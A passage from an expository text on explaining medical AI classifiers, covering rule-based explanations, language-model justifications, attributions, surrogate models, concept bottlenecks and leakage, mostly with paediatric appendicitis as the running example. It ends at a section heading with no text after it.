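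The search kept a rule only if at least 1% of all patients fitted it and developed diabetes, and at least half of those who fitted it developed the disease, compared with 19% of patients overall. This produced 178,814 rules. Luo's program removed those that added little to simpler ones, which left 2,601. A clinician then specified which values could be related to diabetes in a medically meaningful way, and 415 rules remained. Two other doctors each judged about 98% of them clinically meaningful. For 283 of the rules, the system could also suggest an intervention, such as a weight loss programme.

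At least one rule fitted 87.4% of the test patients whom the classifier had correctly flagged. Luo counts these predictions as explained, but the figure only measures how often the system had a suitable rule to display. The rules also fitted 80.3% of all test patients who went on to develop diabetes, including those whom the classifier missed. Out of 1,000 such patients, the classifier, with a sensitivity of 84.4%, would flag 844 and miss 156. The rules would fit 803 of the 1,000, made up of 738 flagged patients and 65 missed ones. So for about 42% of the patients whom the classifier missed, the system had an explanation ready for a prediction that the classifier didn't make.

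Luo gives a good reason why explaining is easier than predicting. A patient often fits some rules that point to the disease and others that point away from it. A program that predicts from rules has to resolve that conflict, but a program that explains a prediction needs only one rule with the same conclusion. Luo's system therefore keeps only the rules that point to diabetes. A similar system for appendicitis could show the child's doctor a rule about tenderness and white cells, but not a rule that counts the absence of rebound tenderness against the disease. Leaving out such rules matters most for false alarms. More than half of the patients whom the diabetes classifier flagged were not diagnosed within the year, and Luo does not report how many of them fitted a rule.

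Luo's rules depend on the classifier in one respect, since they may use only the features it uses. For classifier A, this restriction would keep nausea out of the explanation but allow the surgeon's call. The clinician would then probably remove the call as medically meaningless, and the explanation would omit the largest influence on the prediction. Clinicians don't always remove such inputs, though. One of the approved diabetes rules requires at least 11 doctor visits in three years, which partly reflects how closely doctors were already watching the patient.

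### A language model that argues for the answer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics*, used a language model and a knowledge graph instead of mined rules. A knowledge graph is a collection of linked facts, each consisting of two things and the relation between them. Their system, KPI, predicts a disease from patients' own descriptions on an online consultation site, in four steps:

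1. A language model extracts facts from published descriptions of diseases, and a program merges equivalent ones into a single graph.
2. A neural network turns each disease in the graph into a list of numbers called a prototype. It turns the patient's text, age and sex into another list, and the prediction is the disease whose prototype is most similar to the patient's list.
3. A program collects the facts within two links of the predicted disease and scores how relevant they are to the patient.
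4. A language model receives the patient's text, the name of the predicted disease and the scored facts, with the instruction to explain in under 50 words why this is the predicted disease.

The graph influences the predictions, because the prototypes come from it. But the program in step 3 collects and scores its facts after the prediction, so a high-scoring fact may not have affected the result for this patient. The search also starts from the predicted disease and tends to find support for it, even when the prediction is wrong.

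An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. A patient reported a stuffy nose, a cough, a sore throat, phlegm and two days of fever. KPI predicted pneumonia, citing every symptom except the stuffy nose, which fits a cold better than pneumonia. Google's language model Gemini predicted a common cold from the same text, citing everything but the phlegm. A patient who read either explanation alone would probably find it convincing.

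Four physicians rated 60 of KPI's explanations on a scale from 0 to 5. The averages were 4.3 for medical soundness, 4.1 for fit with the patient's account and 4.2 for clarity. These are good ratings for a justification, but Zhao and colleagues did not test faithfulness.

The case-and-answer design works with any classifier, however complex, even one whose owner keeps it secret. The explanation component can also stay in place when the hospital replaces the classifier. But the component would give the same explanation for two classifiers that gave the same answer for different reasons. A developer who chooses this design should therefore label the component's output as a justification. "Findings that support appendicitis" would be an accurate heading for the child's screen, whereas "Appendicitis is likely because" suggests that the sentence describes how the classifier reached its answer.

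### Putting attributions into words

To say anything specific about the classifier, the explanation component needs measurements of it. The most common kind is an attribution, a number for each input that estimates its contribution to one prediction. When a classifier simply adds up its inputs, as classifier A does, we can calculate attributions exactly:

attribution = weight × (the child's value − the comparison value)

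The attributions depend on the comparison value. If a method compares the patient with a child for whom none of the four statements is true, the attributions are just the weights. Many methods instead compare the patient with the average of past patients. Suppose that, in the hospital's records, staff called a surgeon for 40% of children, while 60% of children had raised white cells, 90% had tenderness and 30% had pain that moved.

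| Input | Compared with a child who has none of the four | Compared with the average child |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon called | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Raised white cells | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Tenderness | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Pain moved | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Both columns are correct. The first adds up to the difference between −3.0 and the child's 1.8, and the second to the difference between the average child's −0.53 and 1.8. Tenderness is close to zero in the second column because nearly every child in the records has it, so it explains little of why this child's result is higher than average. An explanation should state which comparison it uses, since a doctor who reads that tenderness hardly mattered could easily misunderstand.

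In a more complicated classifier, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, so no single weight gives its contribution. Attribution methods run the classifier many times with some inputs changed or hidden and estimate each input's contribution from the results. Different methods can give different estimates for the same prediction.

A list of numbers is tedious to read, so a developer may ask a language model to describe it in a sentence or two, as researchers have done for dementia predictions. For the child, the model would receive the probability, the findings and the attributions, and should write something like "The main reason for the high probability is that someone has called a surgeon. The raised white cell count also contributed." Unlike the sentence currently on the screen, this explanation could alert a doctor to the shortcut.

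This design can fail if the attributions are inaccurate, since even a careful description of them will then be inaccurate, or if the language model describes accurate attributions badly. Because the model has learned from a lot of medical text, it may replace "surgeon called" with "clinical concern", omit the call because it looks out of place among symptoms, or add a reason why tenderness matters that has nothing to do with the classifier. A developer can catch some of these errors automatically by checking that every large attribution appears in the text with the right sign. These are the same completeness and direction checks as before, with the attributions in place of the expert model.

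The vocabulary check can't be used on this text because it would reject the sentence about the surgeon. If doctors also want a medical argument, showing it separately under its own heading is safer than having the language model combine the two.

### Fitting a simpler model to the classifier

Another way to measure a classifier is to imitate it with a surrogate model, a simple model such as a short rule that is fitted to the classifier's outputs. Luo's rules differ because the program fitted them to the patients' actual diagnoses.

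Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, describe the choice a developer faces. A surrogate that copies a large neural network exactly may be as hard to understand as the network. A simple one may not be accurate for every case. A common compromise, which they adopt from an earlier method called LIME, is to fit a separate surrogate for each prediction, using only the case itself and others close to it. They call the share of these cases on which the surrogate and the classifier agree its fidelity:

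fidelity = (cases where both predict the class + cases where neither does) / all cases in the neighbourhood

The table compares classifier A with two rules on the child and on four imaginary children who each differ from the child in one of classifier A's inputs. A probability above 0.5 from classifier A counts as a prediction of appendicitis. The first rule predicts appendicitis exactly when someone has called a surgeon. The second treats the sentence on the screen as a rule and predicts appendicitis exactly when all three findings are present.

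| Case | Log-odds | Classifier A | Surgeon rule | Three-findings rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child | 1.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No surgeon called | −0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| White cells not raised | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| No tenderness | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pain did not move | 1.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fidelity | | | 5/5 | 1/5 |

The surgeon rule agrees with the classifier on every case in this neighbourhood, while the sentence on the screen, read as a rule, agrees with the classifier only on the child. High fidelity can still be misleading, because a rule that predicts appendicitis for everyone would score 4/5 here. Before accepting a surrogate, a developer should compare its fidelity with the score of such a constant rule.

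When a neighbourhood contains few cases, several surrogates may have the same fidelity, meaning that they fit the classifier equally well. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain choose between them with a method modelled on Bayes' theorem, which combines a surrogate's fidelity with its prior plausibility. Experts supply the prior plausibility by specifying which concepts are relevant to the problem. If two surrogates have equal fidelity, the method selects the one that uses relevant concepts.

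This brings in expert knowledge while still requiring the explanation to match the classifier, but it can hide a shortcut. Suppose the neighbourhood consists of ten real children from the records. Staff called a surgeon for seven of them, and these seven are also the only ones with both raised white cells and tenderness. Classifier A predicts appendicitis for exactly these seven, so the rules "surgeon called" and "raised white cells and tenderness" both have a fidelity of 10/10. The expert's preference selects the medical rule, even though classifier A cannot give a child a probability above 0.5 unless staff called a surgeon.

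A developer can break a tie by looking for a case on which the tied rules disagree, such as a child with both findings and no call. Classifier A gives that child a log-odds of at most −0.7, which rules out the medical rule. Developers should try this first and use expert relevance only for ties that remain. Letting relevance outweigh a real difference in fidelity would turn the surrogate back into a justification. In Srinivasan and colleagues' system, the neural network and the surrogate represent a case with the same logical features. Their worked example classifies toy trains, so it can't show how doctors would respond to such explanations.

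### Translating internal features into a doctor's words

A neural network converts its input into several successive lists of numbers before it outputs a diagnosis. An explanation component can translate one of these lists into text. If each number stands for a finding that doctors have named, the design is called a concept bottleneck. Usually the numbers have no such meaning, so the developer has to train a text generator on doctors' reports.

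Spinks and Moens (2019), in *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks*, did this for chest X-rays, using 7,470 images and 3,955 radiology reports. In their system, a text network learned to compress a diagnosis and a description of the image into 300 numbers, and to write both out again from those numbers. An image generator learned to draw a matching X-ray from the 300 numbers and 100 random ones, which supply visual detail that the text does not mention. An image reader learned to produce the 300 numbers from an X-ray. For a new patient, the image reader produces these numbers and the text network turns them into a diagnosis and a description, which serves as the justification.

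Here the diagnosis and the explanation have a common source. If the image reader misses a shadow on the lung, both may be wrong in the same way, which a radiologist could notice by comparing the explanation with the X-ray. KPI's explanations don't provide this clue, because its language model never receives the numbers behind the prediction. But even when the diagnosis and the explanation share a source, they may depend on different parts of it. For example, a network might represent the child with two numbers, one for the staff's suspicion and one for the amount of inflammation. The diagnosis could depend almost entirely on the suspicion, and the explanation almost entirely on the inflammation.

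Training on doctors' text does nothing to prevent this. A text generator typically learns by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the generator considers the doctor's actual text improbable:

loss = −ln P(doctor's text | internal features)

Suppose the doctor's report on the child mentions the raised white cells and the tenderness. A generator that gives this text a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A second generator has learned that the classifier relies on the surgeon's call, so it usually writes about the call. It gives the doctor's text a probability of only 0.05, and its loss is 3.0. Training favours the first generator, although the second is more faithful to the classifier, because the doctor wrote about the patient without knowing how any classifier would work, and the loss has no term for the classifier's reasons. This is the mechanism behind Jacovi and Goldberg's warning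 that plausibility dominates in such designs.

Spinks and Moens asked clinical experts to compare their method's justifications with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. The justifications did significantly better. Spinks and Moens rightly point out that a saliency map doesn't show why the highlighted pixels matter. Still, experts may well prefer a clear description to an unclear map, even if the description is unrelated to the network's decision and the map is closely related to it.

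The system also produces an artificial X-ray for the nearest alternative diagnosis as evidence. To make it, the system changes the numbers until they correspond to a different diagnosis, while keeping the image as similar as possible to the original. This X-ray shows more about the system than the description does, because making it depends on the system's own boundary between the two diagnoses.

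More recent systems such as KPI have a general-purpose language model write the explanation, so they don't need thousands of paired images and reports to train a generator. The language model can also follow instructions about length and style. However, it is not connected to the classifier through shared internal features. In what passes between the components, KPI is closer to the reconstructive explanation of the 1980s than to Spinks and Moens's system.

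### ClaMPAPP from the note to the report

Bateni and Abdolali describe ClaMPAPP, a 2026 system for children with suspected appendicitis that also uses a language model to write its explanations. Suppose a doctor enters a note about a child.

First, the language model Llama 3.1 8B fills in a table of about 36 variables, including nausea, temperature, white cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. The Alvarado score is also in the table, but the system calculates it with a fixed formula, and only if all its components are available.

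Next, a validator compares the values with fixed limits. The white cell count, for example, must lie between 3 and 50 × 10^9/L. If the language model misreads the child's 14.5 as 145, the validator marks the value as missing. But if the model misreads it as 4.5, the value passes because it is within the limits. Bateni and Abdolali acknowledge that their safeguards are weaker against such plausible errors.

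XGBoost then calculates the risk. It can work with missing values because it has learned a default direction for them at each branching point in its trees. Finally, the language model writes the report, which may include a suggestion such as "High risk: consider surgical consultation".

Bateni and Abdolali trained XGBoost on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg, then tested the whole system on 202 other children from that hospital and the 301 from the second hospital, in Düsseldorf. They also had several language models diagnose the children directly from the notes. The table compares the full system with the same Llama model working alone and with GPT-5.5, a much more capable model from OpenAI.

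| System | Missed cases, Regensburg (of 86) | False alarms, Regensburg (of 116) | Missed cases, Düsseldorf (of 230) | False alarms, Düsseldorf (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |

At Regensburg, ClaMPAPP missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms. At Düsseldorf, it missed far fewer cases but raised many more false alarms. The average of sensitivity and specificity there was 66% for ClaMPAPP and 76% for GPT-5.5, so the ranking depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Bateni and Abdolali reasonably give more weight to missed cases, because a delayed diagnosis can lead to a burst appendix.

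They also swapped the two halves of each note to test whether the order of the information mattered. At Regensburg, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.7% for ClaMPAPP and from 74.8% to 62.4% for GPT-5.5. At Düsseldorf, ClaMPAPP's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 76.4%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 70.8% to 79.7%. Separating prediction from language therefore made the system less sensitive to the order of the note, but GPT-5.5 was still more accurate on the swapped Düsseldorf notes.

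There is also some doubt about which classifier produced the Düsseldorf result. In a preliminary comparison of classifiers, XGBoost missed 19 cases there and raised 38 false alarms. LightGBM missed 15 and raised 43, the same figures later given for ClaMPAPP. This could be a coincidence or a mix-up between the two models.

#### Notes made from tables

Bateni and Abdolali turned the hospitals' tables into synthetic notes by inserting each child's values into a fixed text and having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite it more naturally. Each note is a first-person account in which the child reports things like their own Alvarado score. They checked some notes by hand and found 21 errors in about 620 values across 31 Regensburg notes, and 5 errors in about 170 values across ten Düsseldorf notes. An advantage of this method is that the correct values are known, but the notes lack the abbreviations, typing errors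 and copied passages that make real notes harder to read. The same language model wrote and read the notes, which may have made its task easier.

#### What the report writer knows

As Bateni and Abdolali describe the final step of ClaMPAPP, the report writer receives the risk score and the validated findings. When they compare ClaMPAPP with other kinds of system, they give the source of its explanations as "ML attribution + LLM explanation", but they do not describe any step that calculates attributions or passes them to the language model. Judging by the pipeline they describe, ClaMPAPP belongs to the case-and-answer design. If its report emphasises the child's white cells, the language model has chosen them using general medical knowledge, with no information about whether they affected the risk score.

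Bateni and Abdolali tested the predictions, their calibration and their stability, but not the reports. They neither checked the reports for faithfulness nor asked doctors to rate the text. Even without these tests, doctors can use the reports to correct extraction errors, because the reports list the extracted values. For example, a doctor might see a white cell count of 4.5 where the laboratory reported 14.5.

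#### Two doubtful inputs

The table that the language model fills in contains two variables that Bateni and Abdolali don't define, Length_of_Stay and US_Number. Length_of_Stay is presumably the time a child spent in hospital. US_Number could be the number of ultrasound scans or an identifier that links the child to stored images. A count of scans would be incomplete when the child arrives, and an identifier, though available after the first scan, has no medical meaning.

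The classifier probably used both. Bateni and Abdolali describe the completed table as the structured output that the classifier requires, and they give no shorter list of its inputs. But elsewhere they describe those inputs as clinical, laboratory and ultrasound variables, and length of stay doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups.

If XGBoost used the length of stay, it may have learned a shortcut. Children who have an operation may well stay longer than children sent home with a harmless stomach ache, so a long stay would point to appendicitis in past records. The fixed text behind the synthetic notes included all available variables, so the test notes probably contained the length of stay. A doctor examining a new patient could not supply it. XGBoost would follow its default direction for the missing value and still return a risk, without any warning. Its accuracy could then be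 lower than in the tests.

Bateni and Abdolali could settle the question by retraining XGBoost without the two variables and comparing the results at both hospitals. They could also calculate attributions for the existing model and pass them to the language model that writes the report. A large attribution for length of stay could then appear in the report. At present, the language model might receive a stay of six days among the findings, but it gets no information about whether that number raised the risk.

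## Making the prediction pass through its own explanation

ClaMPAPP's report writer can't tell which findings raised the risk, because XGBoost calculates the risk separately. A developer can avoid this with a concept bottleneck, which first predicts the named clinical findings and then computes the diagnosis from them alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions, one applied after the other:

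ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the patient's data, such as an ultrasound image, ĉ is the set of predicted findings, or concepts, and ŷ is the predicted diagnosis. Because f predicts ŷ from ĉ without receiving the image, the image can affect the diagnosis only by changing at least one value in ĉ.

Suppose the child has an ultrasound scan, and an invented classifier B predicts two findings from it. One is a reaction in the tissue around the appendix. The other is the target sign, a pattern of rings that the appendix can form in cross-section. Each finding gets a value between 0 and 1:

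log-odds = −2.0 + 2.5 (tissue reaction) + 1.5 (target sign)

With values of 0.8 and 0.4, the log-odds are 0.6 and the probability is 0.65. A doctor who sees a clear target sign on the scan can change the 0.4 to 1, which raises the probability to 0.82. If the doctor instead finds no tissue reaction and changes the 0.8 to 0, the probability falls to 0.20. A doctor could not correct classifier A this way, because editing the sentence on its screen would not change the 0.86.

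### Nine findings on ultrasound

Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues built concept bottlenecks from 1,709 ultrasound images of 579 children and adolescents (*Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, 2024). They chose nine findings that a physician confirmed were detectable on ultrasound. The table shows how common each finding was and how well one version of the system predicted it.

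| Finding | Share of patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix visible | 76% | 0.83 |
| Free fluid in the abdomen | 43% | 0.59 |
| Reaction in the surrounding tissue | 33% | 0.65 |
| Enlarged, inflamed lymph nodes | 21% | 0.67 |
| Gas in the intestine | 15% | 0.73 |
| Altered layers of the appendix wall | 14% | 0.62 |
| Target sign | 13% | 0.71 |
| Thickened bowel wall | 8% | 0.49 |
| Impacted stool in the colon | 6% | 0.68 |

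The system works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. A second component merges the lists from all of the child's images.
3. Another network predicts the nine findings from the merged list.
4. A small network computes the diagnosis from the nine predicted values.

The second step is needed because each child had between 1 and 15 images, and an image of the lymph nodes may not show the appendix at all. Averaging the lists is the simplest way to merge them, but it dilutes a finding that appears in only one image. For example, a feature with the value 1 in one of five images and 0 in the rest has an average of 0.2. The alternative is an LSTM, a network that processes the images in order and keeps a running summary. The AUC for predicting whether the appendix was visible was 0.52 with a single image, 0.61 with averaging and 0.83 with the LSTM, but the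 LSTM's performance depended on the order of the images.

The last step is also a neural network, so a doctor can read the nine values but can't see how the network combines them. The doctor can still change one value at a time and see how that affects the diagnosis.

A developer can train these steps in sequence or jointly. In sequential training, the system learns to predict the findings first, and those parts then stay fixed while the last step learns the diagnosis. Joint training minimises a single sum:

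total loss = diagnosis loss + α × findings loss

If α is small, the system can reduce the total by predicting the findings less accurately in a way that improves the diagnosis. Sequential training generally gave more accurate findings in this study.

#### Findings that the list leaves out

The nine findings don't include the width of the appendix, because resizing the images removed their scale. But Marcinkevičs and colleagues used the width to define the diagnosis for the 345 patients who had no operation. They recorded appendicitis if the appendix was at least 6 mm wide and either the Alvarado score or a similar paediatric score was at least 4. So for 60% of the patients, the system had no direct access to one of the criteria for the diagnosis it had to predict.

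To compensate for missing findings, the researchers built an extended version that also learns unnamed numbers from the images. Training includes a penalty for overlap between these numbers and the nine findings, and the last step computes the diagnosis from both.

| Basis of the diagnosis | AUC |
|---|---|
| One image, nine findings | 0.64 |
| One image, unrestricted network | 0.70 |
| All images, nine findings | 0.73 |
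| All images, unrestricted network | 0.76 |
| All images, nine findings and unnamed numbers | 0.80 |

With all images, restricting the system to the nine findings lowered the AUC by 0.03. The test set was a tenth of the patients, or about 58 children, and results varied by several hundredths between training runs. The true drop could therefore be zero or considerably larger than 0.03.

Marcinkevičs and colleagues conclude that a system can be understandable to doctors and open to correction without losing performance. But their best result comes from the version with unnamed numbers. A doctor using that version would see nine findings beside a diagnosis that might depend mostly on the unnamed numbers. Their public web tool uses a version without them.

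#### Correcting a finding

To simulate a doctor's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted findings in the test data with the ones in the hospital's records. No clinician corrected the system during real use. The AUC for the diagnosis rose steadily as they replaced more findings, reaching a median of about 0.85. The version with unnamed numbers improved only slightly. It had less room to improve, but its design may also have limited the gain, since correcting a finding doesn't change the unnamed numbers.

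Corrections also improved predictions of whether the child would have surgery, but made no visible difference to predictions of complicated appendicitis. Even the gain for the diagnosis may be overstated, because the experts who recorded the findings may have seen things during the examination that the stored images do not show.

### Two earlier designs

Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays*, had already combined neural networks with a final step that doctors can read. One network predicts signs such as fluid around the lungs. A second network uses the X-ray and those predictions to look for two kinds of cloudy area, ground-glass opacity and air-space opacification. A decision tree then applies conditions to the predicted findings until it reaches a diagnosis, and the system translates the path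 taken through the tree into text.

The system correctly diagnosed 97.3% of 328 test X-rays, compared with 98.5% for a single network that went straight from image to diagnosis. The difference was not statistically significant. But only 30 of the X-rays came from patients with COVID-19, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 91% of the time. The decision tree found 23 of the 30 cases, and the single network found 26.

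The text could also omit the condition that decided a case. A radiologist had labelled the opacities only on the COVID-19 X-rays. The researchers recorded them as absent in healthy patients and as unknown in patients with pneumonia or tuberculosis, and the second network learned to give "unknown" as one of its answers. In the training data, that answer identified patients with another lung disease, so the tree could use it to rule out COVID-19. Khincha and colleagues removed statements about missing values from the displayed text for simplicity, but acknowledged that these values can help the prediction.

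One radiologist rated the explanations for 30 cases. The radiologist found the text at least somewhat useful in 18 cases, and better than a plain table of the predicted findings in 13 of those. The radiologist found heat maps of the image at least somewhat useful in 21 cases, but better than a simple outline of the lungs in only 5 of those.

In *Learning to Predict with Supporting Evidence*, Raghu, Guttag and colleagues (2021) wanted to show doctors quantities that are hard to measure. Their network uses an electrocardiogram and eight other values, such as blood pressure and age, to predict whether a heart patient will die within six months. It also outputs five quantities, including cardiac output (how much blood the heart pumps per minute) and the resistance of the blood vessels. Doctors often need an invasive procedure to measure these two accurately.

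Training ties the five quantities to the patient's measurements through known physiology. For example, the network estimates the lengths in seconds of the two phases of a heartbeat, which must reproduce the measured heart rate:

heart rate = 60 / (length of contraction + length of relaxation)

For a patient with a heart rate of 75 beats per minute, the two lengths must add up to 0.8 seconds. A similar model calculates blood pressure from all five quantities.

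Training also ties each quantity to the predicted risk:

P(quantity | risk) = risk × P(quantity | died) + (1 − risk) × P(quantity | survived)

Suppose 60% of the patients who died and 20% of the survivors had a low cardiac output. If the predicted risk is 0.9, the formula gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 for low cardiac output. If the risk is 0.1, the probability is 0.24. Because training favours probable combinations, the network learns to report a low cardiac output together with a high risk.

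The method had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for the same kind of network without the five quantities. It also distinguished low from normal cardiac output fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.78. But the network does not compute the risk from the quantities, so correcting the cardiac output would not change the prediction. The link between them can even make a mistake look better supported, because a wrongly low risk tends to come with normal quantities. Raghu and colleagues show a patient who had a bad outcome despite a low predicted risk, and whose two displayed quantities were just inside the normal range. They suggest that such borderline values could prompt a doctor to monitor the patient more closely. They call the quantities "supporting evidence" rather than an "explanation", because nothing guarantees that the quantities caused the prediction.

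### Findings that carry extra information

Even if a system computes the diagnosis only from the displayed findings, a finding's value can carry information beyond what its name describes, a problem researchers call leakage.

The original ultrasound images contained marks and distance measurements that examiners had added, and Marcinkevičs and colleagues used a program to erase them. Suppose another developer leaves faint traces behind, and examiners tend to mark the appendix when they suspect appendicitis. The developer's system has just one finding:

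log-odds = −2.0 + 10 (target sign)

Two children have no target sign. The network gives the first a value of 0.1 for the sign and the second, whose image has traces of a mark, 0.3. Both values are below 0.5, so the screen shows "target sign absent" for both children, but their predicted probabilities of appendicitis are 0.27 and 0.73. The examiner's suspicion has affected the diagnosis through the value for a sign that neither child has, much as the call to the surgeon affects classifier A.

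Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. A doctor who agrees that the target sign is absent might set its value to 0, which lowers both probabilities to 0.12. If the second child has appendicitis, this medically accurate correction makes the prediction worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that corrections can reduce a leaking system's accuracy in this way.

The developer could round every finding to 0 or 1 before the last step, which would give both children a probability of 0.12 from the start. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such rounding an ad hoc restriction on information. Rounding blocks the leak in this example, but it also removes information about uncertainty, since 0.45, which is close to undecided, and 0.02, which is nearly certain, both become 0. Some newer systems instead represent each finding by a list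 of numbers, which can improve accuracy but tends to increase leakage.

#### Measuring the leak

Leakage doesn't lower a system's accuracy, so ordinary performance tests can miss it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* compares the system's accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the true findings:

leakage = accuracy with predicted findings − best possible accuracy with true findings

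A negative result counts as zero. For example, if the true findings allow an accuracy of at most 80% and the system reaches 86%, the other 6 points must come from extra information. A result of zero is less informative, because a system that predicts the findings badly could leak and still stay below 80%. The measure does not apply to systems with an openly separate path, such as the unnamed numbers in the ultrasound study.

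*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the findings least related to the diagnosis. A developer trains one simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from the true values of these findings, and another to predict it from the network's values. If impacted stool did not help predict appendicitis in the records, but the network's value for it predicted appendicitis well, that value would be leaking.

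Other measures calculate how much more information a finding's predicted value carries about the diagnosis than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.05 for a standard bottleneck and about 0.10 for two designs with richer representations. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its findings, so a low leakage score can't show that a system uses its findings. These figures come from a single training run. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage, and left real datasets for later work.

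A developer can also check whether the diagnosis depends on the findings by changing them. Dong, Lin and Yang (2025), in *CoPA*, did this with a system that diagnoses skin lesions. Correcting one or two wrong findings per image raised accuracy from 86.0% to 86.5% and 87.1%, respectively. Making one or two correct findings wrong lowered it to 83.6% and 82.8%. They conclude that the explanations are faithful. The results show that the findings affect the diagnosis, but the test set had only about 124 images, so a drop of 2.4 points is about three images. A leaking finding would also affect the diagnosis, so this test can't rule out leakage.

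*AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that fits a bottleneck to the behaviour of an existing black box, and warns that the bottleneck may reproduce the black box's shortcuts without exposing them. The method names its concepts automatically, and the paper recommends that people review the names before using them for important decisions.

#### What the restriction costs

According to *Certified, Not Explained* (2026), bottlenecks generally give up some accuracy in return for findings that users can correct, and leakage inflates their reported accuracy. Part of a bottleneck's score may come from information that the restriction should have excluded, so the measured loss of accuracy can be smaller than the true loss.

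The amount of accuracy lost also depends on the method. In Dong and colleagues' comparison on one set of skin images, an older bottleneck model had an AUC of 0.73, and a hybrid version, which adds a path around the named findings, reached 0.83. Their own system reached 0.92 without such a path, so better recognition of the findings can recover a lot of accuracy. But they compared it only with other concept-based systems, so we don't know how an unrestricted network would have done on the same images.

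### The dispute over separate explanations

Many medical classifiers are not bottleneck models, and scholars disagree about whether doctors should then receive a separate explanation. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should not generally require one. They mainly object to approximations such as surrogate models, which never match the black box perfectly. They say these give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and an inexact one can mislead people investigating a mistake. Requiring explanations could also keep accurate systems off the market because they are hard to approximate.

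Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, offers a good reply. An explanation doesn't have to be a perfect copy, since scientists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, which is also a simplification. The rule "appendicitis if someone called a surgeon" is a crude account of classifier A, but a doctor would learn the most important thing about the classifier from it. However, physicists know when the gas law stops working, and a doctor usually doesn't know when an explanation does. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models. Babic and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against explanations that nobody has tested.

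#### Is proven accuracy enough?

According to what Holm calls the Validation View, doctors may rely on an unexplained system if it has passed the kind of tests that medicine uses for drugs and devices. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain long before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it gives reasons may miss more diagnoses and get only doubtful reasons in return.

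But tests measure performance for particular patients and working habits. Suppose classifier A performs well where staff call a surgeon only when they suspect appendicitis, and is then used at a hospital where they call one for every child with abdominal pain. A child there with tenderness, but without raised white cells or moving pain, gets a log-odds of −3.0 + 2.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 and a probability of 0.57. Defenders of validation can answer that the second hospital should test the classifier on its own patients and keep monitoring it. This would reveal the false alarms, but staff would still need some explanation of how the classifier works to find their cause.

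Validation is also necessary. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. In 2021, they noted that most medical AI devices in the United States had reached the market by a route that usually requires no clinical trial.

#### What a patient needs to know

Holm argues for explanation in decisions that doctors and patients make together. He discusses a system that recommends a double mastectomy and lists the likely side effects, but gives no reason for ranking this treatment above the others. The doctor can tell the patient that the system is usually accurate, but Holm argues that this isn't enough for a real discussion, because she cannot weigh the recommendation against what matters to her. He concedes that proven accuracy may be enough for some other medical decisions.

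If the doctor can find independent evidence for the recommendation, the patient arguably needs mostly a justification, meaning the evidence about her cancer, the alternatives and their results. The doctor can provide that without knowing how the system works, just as doctors discuss drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. An unfaithful explanation could even make her consent less informed, because she would believe that the system had considered reasons it never used. But if the system's output is the only reason to prefer the more drastic operation, she has good grounds to ask what it is based on.

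### When each design is reasonable

A concept bottleneck suits tasks where doctors can name the relevant findings and check them themselves, as they can with many signs on ultrasound. The network must also be able to predict those findings. In the ultrasound study, the network's predictions of a thickened bowel wall were no better than guessing, so displaying that finding could mislead a doctor. A developer should report how accurately the network predicts each finding and test for leakage before telling doctors that the displayed findings determine the diagnosis.

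If the named findings leave out too much, adding unnamed numbers may be worth the loss of clarity. The system could then show two probabilities, one calculated with the child's own unnamed numbers and one with average ones. If they differed greatly, the doctor would know that the named findings do not account for the prediction.

Using an unrestricted classifier without an explanation is reasonable if it is clearly more accurate and trials have tested it with similar patients and users. Babic and colleagues give the example of a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms in electrocardiograms. A hospital can still add a separate justification, as long as the screen labels it as one.

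When a treatment is scarce, patients can reasonably ask that the rules for who receives it be known in advance. For a system that allocates a limited number of dialysis machines to patients, Babic and colleagues recommend a model that people can read directly, even if it is less accurate. A bottleneck would not be fully readable in this way if a neural network still had to predict the findings from an image.

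## Deciding what to do when the classifier and expert knowledge disagree

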